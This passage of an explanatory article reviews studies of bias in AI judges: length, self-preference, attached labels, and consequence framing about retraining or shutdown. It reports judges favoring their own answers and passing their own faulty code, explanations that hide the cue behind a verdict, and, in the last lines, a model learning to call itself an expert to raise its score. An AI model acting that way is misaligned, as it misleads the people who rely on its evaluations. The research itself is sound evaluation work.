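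It is less certain that the judges were rewarding padding. Soumik attributes the other 16 pairs to the model's attempts to expand an answer sometimes coming out shorter than the original. In those pairs the longer answer would be the original, not a padded copy. He also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly prefers text with headings and lists to plain prose with the same content, and the expanded answers may have had more of both. But formatting can't explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 4 preferred it nearly as strongly and did not favor the longer answers under the plain prompt.

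### When the longer answer is better

A judge that ignored length would still choose a longer answer if it was more complete. To check for this, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut them at sentence boundaries to an average of 182. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the complete answer every time, GPT-4o did so on 96% of pairs, and Llama on 88%.

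A judge that only counted words would get every pair right, so this result alone doesn't show that a judge reads for content. With the same plain prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the padded answers, so they probably chose the complete answers for their content. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama favored the longer answer in both tests. They chose it more consistently when it really was better, so they may be noticing completeness as well. But the complete answers were about 300 words longer than the truncated ones, compared with a difference of 114 words in the padded pairs, so a preference for length could produce the same pattern.

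A better test would include pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be right. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. A judge that is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer answer is correct and 70% of the pairs where the shorter one is has a bias of +0.20. This measure works on natural pairs because it compares verdicts with known answers, but it assumes that the two sets of pairs are equally difficult.

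Borisov and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used mathematics questions that stated their own answers. Models often wrote long, unnecessary calculations anyway. When GPT-4 judged the responses, it tended to prefer the long one even when it was wrong and a short one was right.

### The direction varies

Not every judge favors longer answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on elementary mathematics problems. One, based on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates current chatbots, was right on 83.7% of pairs when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise, a difference of 34 percentage points. The other four did 8 to 25 points better when the correct solution was concise. The paper also tries to remove information about length from the models' activations.

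The evidence that any of Soumik's judges prefers shorter answers is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. The difference between Claude and Llama is much larger and is unlikely to be chance alone, so the judges probably do differ, even if it isn't clear that Claude prefers shorter answers.

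The prompt also affects the score. With the longer prompt, Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. The rubric included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have led the judges to favor longer answers. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without the rubric also raised its score, to +0.26.

The prompt that made Claude favor longer answers more also raised its agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who chose a prompt by agreement alone would have picked this one without noticing the shift toward longer answers. A fixed length penalty that suited Llama would be too harsh for Claude.

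## Letting a judge score its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output more than its quality warrants. It matters whenever the same model writes and grades, as when DeepSeek trains a model on the model's own verdicts, or when GPT-4 Turbo compares other models' answers with its own on AlpacaEval.

Authorship is harder to test than order or length, because a tester can only change an answer's author by replacing the whole answer. The replacement will also differ in quality and style, and either could explain a different verdict. Much of the research on self-preference therefore aims to rule out other explanations.

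### Recognition

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize the same articles. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in one prompt which summary was better and in another which one the model had written. They averaged the model's probabilities over both orders of the summaries, because GPT-4 reversed its preference on 25% of pairs after a swap and Llama 2 on 89%.

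GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favored their own summaries. They also recognized their own summaries more often than chance, with GPT-4 right 73.5% of the time. But Llama 2 could tell its summaries only from human ones, not from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost never identified the summary as its own, even when it was.

The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it inferred self-preference from the judges' disagreements. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If both applied the same standard, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 125%, so either at least one model is favoring its own work, or each applies a different standard that happens to suit its own writing.

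To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles. This raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. It also held when the test articles came from the other dataset.

As a control, they trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels in two summaries. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers took as a sign that fine-tuning itself had not distorted the result. A simpler explanation may be that the models carried their training over to both test questions, which also show two summaries and ask for a choice. A model trained to pick the longer summary might pick it both when asked which is better and when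 asked which it wrote. Its two scores would then match and put it on the line, even if recognition played no part in its preferences.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove their hypothesis. In a more direct test, they labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labeled as its own. The labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

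### Familiarity

A judge could favor its own text without recognizing it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor familiar text, which they measured by perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*))

where *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely.

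If the cause is familiarity rather than recognition, a judge should also favor predictable answers written by other models. Wataoka and colleagues tested this with six small open models, using pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose each one. Four of the six judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which supports familiarity over recognition.

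However, they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) later found, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and output length than to perplexity. The cause is still unsettled, and different judges may favor their own text for different reasons.

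### When a fair judge looks biased

Both explanations assume that the bias exists. The first reason to doubt this is that a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. If its answers are better than a rival's on 80% of questions, a fair judge should choose them 80% of the time, even if the judge is the model itself.

Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the judge with human voters:

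bias = P(judge agrees | people preferred its own answer) − P(judge agrees | people preferred the other answer)

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them on 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed on 118 of 278 (42.5%). The difference of 52.0 percentage points is the largest among the eight judges.

In the same data, people chose GPT-4's answer 87.6% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 89.9% of the time, a difference of only about two points. The measure makes the bias look very large because it puts so much weight on the 278 pairs that GPT-4 lost, and some of those losses were probably a matter of taste. In one, a user asked for a list of "the blue items". GPT-4 explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, which was just a list.

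If human votes contain mistakes, even a perfect judge can get a high bias score on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better on 900 of 1,000 pairs and people vote wrongly on one pair in ten. They will choose GPT-4's answer on 820 pairs, and a perfect judge will agree on 810 of these, or 98.8%. They will choose the other answer on 180 pairs, but 90 of those votes are mistakes, so the perfect judge will agree on only 50%. Its measured bias is 0.488, close to GPT-4's actual figure. GPT-4 may still have favored its own answers, but a high score on this measure isn't enough to show that it did.

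Testers can use a more reliable standard than single votes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which it calls "gold judges", though it concedes that stronger models might serve better and that other biases could still affect the results. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, testers can check the answers directly and keep only the questions that the judge got wrong and the other model got right. On these questions, any vote for the judge's own answer is undeserved.

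Pairing a judge's own wrong answer with a correct one still doesn't isolate self-preference, because a judge that could not solve a question may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If it guesses, it will choose its own answer about half the time, and the test will record a self-preference of 50% even though authorship had no effect on its choices.

### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this second problem. It works as follows:

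1. Keep a question only if the judge's own answer lost to the answer of another model, called the reference. The correct solution decides who lost, or a panel of outside models where there is no correct solution.
2. Ask the judge to compare its own losing answer with the reference answer in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Find a third model whose answer to the same question also lost to the reference. Put this answer in place of the judge's own and ask again. If there are several such answers, average the results.
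4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

In symbols, let *a* be the judge's own losing answer to question *x*, *b* the third model's losing answer, and *r* the reference answer. If *s*(*x*, *a*, *r*) is the probability that the judge votes for *a* over *r*, the difference is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, *a*, *r*) − *s*(*x*, *b*, *r*)

The remaining self-preference is the average of Δ over all questions. A judge that guesses gives each wrong answer 50%, so its Δ is zero.

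Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of the vote on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. Earlier methods would have reported this as a self-preference of 30.0%. But it gave other models' wrong answers 36.5%, so it was slightly harder on its own mistakes, and its updated figure, the difference between the two shares, was −6.5%.

Google's Gemma-2-9B shows the opposite result on AlpacaEval. It gave its own losing answers 43.5% and other models' losing answers 20.6%, leaving a gap of 22.9 points. General difficulty with the questions can't easily explain this gap, because the questions and reference answers were the same in both cases.

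The table gives these two results and five others. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge | Dataset | Vote for own losing answer | Vote for another model's losing answer | Difference | Significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 | Yes |
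| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | No |

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-3B voted for wrong answers about half the time whoever wrote them, as a guessing judge would. The larger Qwen2.5 models preferred their own answers more clearly, with the difference rising from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 points at 72 billion. The control reverses the impression given by the raw votes in some cases, but even with it, larger models show more self-preference.

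Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably help. It raised the difference for Qwen2.5-14B from −2.8 to 18.4 points on competition mathematics, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU.

### What the 89.6% means

Roytburg and colleagues describe their results differently in the abstract and the introduction. In the abstract, they report that 51% of examples stay statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the effect survived. In the introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which would mean that most of it disappeared.

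The paper's table of results supports the introduction. It has 54 rows, each for one judge on one dataset, and the difference is significantly above zero in 28 of them, or 52%, so the 51% apparently refers to rows, not individual examples. The 89.6% is the average relative drop over the 50 rows left after excluding the two news datasets. For instance, Gemma-2-9B's fall from 43.5% to 22.9% counts as a relative drop of 47.4%.

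However, this doesn't mean that a typical judge keeps a tenth of its bias. Judges with a negative difference have drops of more than 100%, which offset some of the self-preference that remains in other judges. The relative drop also makes the remaining effect look small. A judge that always voted for its own wrong answers and guessed on everyone else's would fall from 100% to 50%, so half of its measured self-preference would disappear even though it could hardly be more biased.

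In the 28 rows that stayed significant, the judge gave its own losing answers an average of about 10 percentage points more than other models' losing answers, ranging from 1.0 to 23.3. In 21 of the 54 rows, the difference was zero or negative. Some judges therefore seem to prefer their own answers, but by less than the earlier figures suggested, and many judges don't show this preference.

### How well the answers match

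The control depends on the two losing answers being equally bad, but it only guarantees that both lost to the same reference. On XSUM, the other losing summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. They may well have been better than GPT-4's summaries while still losing, and GPT-4 would then be right to give them more votes. So the negative figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 undervalues its own work, and it doesn't fully refute the original finding by Panickssery and colleagues on the same datasets.

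To check the match, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models that had given the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, code and MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B still gave its own version 13.5 points more, Qwen2.5-32B 11.8 points and Qwen2.5-72B 7.9 points. This is probably the strongest evidence that some self-preference survives, because the judge can't be favoring its own conclusion when both answers share it. The reasoning still differs, though, so the judge could be recognizing its own writing, favoring familiar phrasing or responding to a better explanation.

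Nearly all of these judges came out in 2024 or earlier. Pombal and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with rubrics that a program could check. Some criteria were simple instructions such as "no commas", and others were tests that code had to pass. The researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that its own answer had failed, and divided that rate by the same rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

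On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, meaning it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own program as in another model's. GPT-5 was still right on 97% of all its verdicts, and the ratio can become very large when a judge rarely makes mistakes about other models. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically clear for only two.

Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot, since a strong programmer's code tends to fail in subtle ways. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges judged them correctly, and GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74 in the hardest group. The ratio for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in that group, which is compatible with no bias.

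This control may not account for a more specific explanation. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes a solution, it may misread the problem the same way when it grades that solution. It would then pass its own faulty program, but also anyone else's program with the same fault. Average difficulty across 12 judges doesn't capture a misreading specific to GPT-5. Testing whether GPT-5 also passes another model's program with the same mistake would help detect one, but nobody seems to have done this.

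### Telling the judge whose answer it is

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having the judges score selections of prewritten sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The selections still reflected each model's tendencies, since a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made them.

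Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. To separate quality from self-preference, Chae and colleagues fitted the formula

score = β₀ + β · own + judge + selector + selection

Here "own" is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The last three terms account for how strict the judge is, how good the selecting model's choices usually are, and how good this particular selection is. With all ten judges, β was 0.181. Two judges gave almost every selection the same few scores, and without them β fell to 0.003.

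This average of nearly zero may hide differences between judges. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary from judge to judge, they found no significant self-preference overall, but the effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points. Some judges may have favored their own selections while others marked theirs down.

In a second experiment, they told the judges who had made each selection, but not always truthfully. For each judge, they matched its own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally in the first experiment. Each selection then appeared once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model".

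The label alone changed the scores. Judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 when they were labeled as the judge's own and 4.50 when they were labeled as another model's. Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. Actual authorship made almost no difference in this experiment because the researchers had matched the selections on the judge's own earlier scores. The evidence that authorship itself had little effect comes from the first experiment.

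All ten judges scored answers higher when the answers were labeled as their own than when they were labeled as another model's, but not in the same way. Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers labeled as its own higher than unlabeled ones, and scored answers labeled as another model's about the same as unlabeled ones. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its scores for answers labeled as another model's.

The effect may also depend on what the judge is scoring. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 full research proposals, which they had another model rewrite into a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.196 on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116.

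Familiarity can't explain the effect of the labels, because the selections were identical. Chae and colleagues also argue that a preference for familiar text should have appeared in the first experiment, since each model made characteristic choices. This argument is less convincing, because Wataoka and colleagues' theory is about predictable wording, and here all ten models used the same sentences.

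Most judges don't receive a label saying "your own selection", so the label probably matters only in systems that ask a model to review a draft described as its own. Model names may work differently. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with the ranking that outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge in the main test ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did. Showing the names of the models reduced this effect by about 8%, so hiding them would not have helped.

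### Measuring without correct answers

Comparing a judge with a panel of outside judges doesn't require a known correct answer, so the method is useful for advice and other open-ended questions. But if the judge ranks its own answer higher than the panel does, it may be biased, or it may give weight to something that the panel does not.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead look for answers of equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The scoring cost $77.81. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores were no more than 0.25 apart. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against other models' equally good answers in both orders. Its self-preference is

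β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often it chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ comes from pairs that don't include the judge's own answer. In each pair, one answer is the target, and ρ₀ is how often the judge chose the target both times.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in both orders on 74.1% of pairs. Subtracting its baseline of 43.4% gives a self-preference of 0.307, the highest of the 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229 (19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%), so it favored other models' answers. Self-preference was clearly positive for eight models, negative for nine and close to zero for three.

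The method may label many pairs of answers "equal" when they differ in quality. The two scoring models' scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts agreed with the sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time on deliberately difficult cases, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out such errors.

The baseline is the more serious problem. Yang and colleagues intended it to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But they define it over all ordered pairs, so each answer in a pair is the target once. Whenever the judge chooses the same answer in both orders, that pair adds one success in two tries. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences are. A judge that always chose the longer answer, and always wrote the longest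 one itself, would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 even if authorship had no effect on its choices.

The baseline accounts for position bias, but the test can hardly detect a preference for any author when a judge chooses by position almost every time. Llama 3.2 3B's self-preference of −0.001 is therefore weak evidence that it is fair. It chose its own answer in both orders on only 0.7% of pairs, the same as its baseline, and swapping the answers almost always changed which one it chose.

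As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tested having the judge compare the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then pick the one that wins on most of them. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in the models with a large bias. Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges from different families, which also reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

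A judge's self-preference changes with the task and the measure, so a single figure for it is of limited use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers in the study by Yang and colleagues. But Pombal and colleagues found that it was 1.78 times as likely to excuse a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. On medical conversations, the ratio was 0.93, too close to 1 to show a bias in either direction.

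## Attaching a label or claim to an unchanged answer

A tester can change the claimed author of an answer without changing the answer itself, whereas changing the real author would mean replacing the answer. For example, the tester can add "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field" below a pair of answers, then attach that claim to the other answer and see whether the verdict changes. The same method works for a claimed date, an endorsement or a statement about what will happen after the verdict. Because both answers stay word for word the same, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the added text. The experiment with the "your own selection" labels also used this method.

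In these tests the claim is a surface cue, because the tester made it up or assigned it without regard to quality. The judge's input doesn't reveal this, and outside a test a source or a date can be real evidence of quality.

### CALM

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, drew up a list of 12 biases, based partly on earlier studies, and built a benchmark called CALM that tests for each with an automatic edit. Position, verbosity and self-preference are on the list. So are emotional tone, flawed reasoning, step-by-step instructions and a note that an answer is a revised version. The other five edits leave the answer's own wording alone and attach something to it:

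- a claim that most people prefer it ("bandwagon")
- the name of a well-known model in place of "Assistant A" ("compassion fade")
- an irrelevant remark, such as that the assistant loves eating pasta ("distraction")
- an identity, such as female or refugee ("diversity")
- an invented citation ("authority")

For these five, Ye and colleagues used pairs from preference datasets, which record which answer is better. The judges, leading models of 2024, compared each pair, then compared it again both unchanged and with the edit. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the pair was repeated unchanged, and the robustness rate is the share that stayed the same after the edit.

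| Judge | Repetition | Claimed majority | Model names | Irrelevant remark | Identity | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 68.8% | 86.2% | 71.3% | 67.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 63.8% | 85.8% | 72.9% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 79.1% | 86.8% | 79.0% | 81.4% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 69.0% | 83.5% | 81.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 61.0% | 87.5% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 86.5% |
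| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 71.0% | 87.7% | 78.5% | 82.6% | 77.9% |

A robustness rate is hard to interpret without the repetition rate in the first column. GPT-4 Turbo changed 14.5% of its verdicts when a note gave an assistant's identity, but it also changed 14.4% when it saw the same prompt again. The claimed majority had a much clearer effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 91.5% of its verdicts on repetition and only 61.0% after the claim, even though it was among the steadiest judges on most other cues. Subtracting one rate from the other gives only an approximate effect, because some of the tests used only 150 of the 439 pairs.

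*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reran nine of the tests in October 2026 and found several weaknesses in the original design. CALM's released data always put the better answer first, as RewardBench did, and most of its invented citations seem to belong to other questions. The design also had no control for the effect of adding a note, regardless of its content.

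Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers, generated new citations and added a neutral note saying that an assistant was a software engineer. They called a cue a bias only if it clearly changed more than 5% of verdicts after they subtracted the changes that occur when a judgment is repeated.

By this standard, none of their five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was biased by a claimed majority or a famous model's name. Some effect may remain, since the claimed majority still changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance. It changed 26 and 27 in 100 for two typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Adapting a model for judging can apparently bring back a bias that the original had nearly lost.

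For the typed decision models, identity notes changed a median of 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and the neutral control, the software engineer note, changed 4, so the identities themselves seem to have had no effect.

Invented citations still affect judgments, but the typed decision models favored answers without them, the opposite of the bias CALM describes. The median model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. A test that put citations only on worse answers, as CALM's examples do, would have made these models look better than they are. The 2026 language-model judges were also biased when the citation was on the better answer.

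### *The Silent Judge*

Robustness rates show only how many verdicts changed. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) examined which label the judge favored and how it explained its choice. The study used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing. All the texts were written by people. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both at temperature 0.

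Below each pair of texts, the prompt gave each text a source (human expert, human author, language model or unknown) or a date (1950 or 2025). The next condition swapped the two labels but kept the texts in the same order, so a preference for the first text would affect both conditions equally.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the dates reversed, it chose that answer 42% of the time. The study calls this difference of 30 percentage points the verdict shift. The table gives every shift, and a positive number means the judge favored the first label in the row.

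| Labels compared | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | +30 | +16 | +16 | +4 |
| Expert over unknown | +18 | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | +7 | +14 | +3 | +6 |
| Human over language model | +4 | +16 | +6 | +22 |
| Language model over unknown | +4 | +4 | +5 | +5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude from these figures that the judges rank sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for the top and bottom of this ranking is weak. They tested the expert label with one judge on one dataset and never compared it directly with the human label. The "language model" label led "unknown" by only 4 or 5 points each time. With 100 pairs, a 5-point shift could be luck even in the most favorable case, where exactly five verdicts changed, all in the same direction. The 30-point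 shift is too large to be luck.

A label's effect also depends on which label it is compared with. On LitBench, Gemini favored "human" over "unknown" by 6 points and "language model" over "unknown" by 5. If each label had a fixed effect, the gap between "human" and "language model" would be about 1 point, but the measured gap was 22. Gemini may react more to the contrast between people and machines than to either label alone.

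Each shift is a net figure, so a shift of 30 points means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. Because the two labels swap places, the shift also can't show whether GPT-4o rewards the date 2025 or penalizes 1950.

The judges had to give a short reason for every choice. They cited clarity, fluency or completeness, and no judge mentioned any of the labels on any dataset.

The prompt may partly explain this omission, since it asked the judges to consider correctness and clarity and to give only a brief explanation. The required format also put the choice before the explanation. Because a language model writes its output in order, the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

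*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the study to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's shifts are mostly identical to the earlier ones, so the new evidence comes mainly from the other five. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3-235B chose between stories labeled as written by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Gender labels had almost no effect, with shifts between −6 and +4 points.

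None of the six judges was new by 2026. The rerun of CALM suggests that the latest models may resist labels better, but it didn't test dates or claims of expertise.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

The added text can also be about the judge's own task. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges that their scores would have consequences for the model that wrote the answer. They used pointwise judging, in which the judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

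The 1,520 answers came in four types: good answers, flawed ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. In one example, a good answer warns the reader never to store bleach and ammonia together. The flawed version explains the same reaction and mentions that it goes faster at higher concentrations, but leaves out the warning. In the baseline condition, the system prompt said only that the judge was a helpful assistant. Each of the other three conditions added one of these statements:

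- models with consistently low scores will undergo retraining
- models with consistently low scores will be shut down permanently
- models with consistently high scores will be released to millions of users

The three judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. On the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, the largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1's judgments of flawed answers. DeepSeek-R1 labeled 33.1% of these answers unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% after the statement about release, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. The statement about retraining lowered the rate by 7.1 points and the one about shutdown by 2.3. The abstract links the 9.8-point drop to the threats of retraining and shutdown, but the drop came from the promise of release.

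The average effect is much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report averages between −2.2 and −3.5 points for each judge and statement across the two safety benchmarks, but the averages in their detailed results are between −0.3 and −2.6. Several of the reported figures match the averages for HarmBench alone. Over all judges, statements and types of answer, the shift was about −2.7 points on HarmBench and −0.5 on WildGuard. Of the 72 individual comparisons, 46 moved toward leniency, 16 moved toward strictness and 10 didn't change. That is still a clear tendency toward leniency, but the comparisons aren't independent. All three statements are compared with the same baseline result, so a baseline that happened to be strict would make all three look lenient.

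It is also unclear whether the judges responded to the consequences. If they had, the threat of shutdown should have had more effect than the threat of retraining, and the promise of release should have made them stricter. Gupta and colleagues predicted both results, but neither occurred. All three statements began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an evaluation, so any text of that kind might have the same effect. The study did not test a neutral statement, such as one saying that the evaluation takes place every month, to rule this out.

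Other changes to a prompt also affect how strict a judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that a leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, so extra length alone may push judges toward strictness rather than leniency. Judges also differ in how much a system prompt affects them. In *SLMJury* (2026), an instruction to be lenient lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10 points, while Qwen3-14B hardly changed under any of six such instructions.

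Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and report finding none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the bias is invisible in the reasoning. But their keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", some of which should have appeared by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous requests. A count of exactly zero may mean that the search failed, for instance because it ran on empty text. Adding a few passages that mention retraining would show whether the software can find them.

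### What a judge's explanation is worth

The label studies give better evidence that explanations are unreliable. In the 2026 follow-up, swapping the stories' dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between them by 71 points, which means at least 71 of 100 verdicts changed. None of its explanations mentioned a date, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

A judge can also mention a label that has little visible effect on its verdicts. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on ELI5, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. It may have mentioned ethnicity to dismiss it, or changes in opposite directions may have canceled out. It mentioned dates in 57% of its explanations, and those labels shifted its verdicts by 32 points. Whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the label affected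 the verdict.

Judges' explanations sometimes reveal a bias. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which the explanations attributed a preference for an answer to its citations, which were fake. They also asked two models to look for bias in a judging prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the claim of majority support in 92% of cases. Yet the same model was the most easily swayed by that claim when it acted as a judge.

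A judge's explanation may still help a person find a factual error to check or a cue to test. But to find out whether the cue changed the verdict, the tester has to remove it or move it to the other answer and run the judge again.

### When a label is real evidence

A judge can be right to take account of a label. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and an expert is more likely than a stranger to be right about a detail that the judge can't check. Even a small difference in reliability can justify changing many verdicts when the judge has to pick a winner. Suppose 20 of 100 pairs look evenly matched, and experts' answers are better in 55% of such pairs. A judge that always chose the more probable winner would follow the expert label on all 20. Swapping the labels would then change 20 verdicts, even though the judge gave the label no more weight than it deserved.

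Swapping the labels only partly answers this objection. Every answer appears once with each label, so the labels are uninformative within the test, but the judge receives one prompt at a time, and nothing in it shows that the labels are arbitrary. The swap does show that the judge accepts a claim that anyone could type. In training, this is a problem even if the claim would usually be true, because a model can learn to call itself an expert when doing so raises its score.

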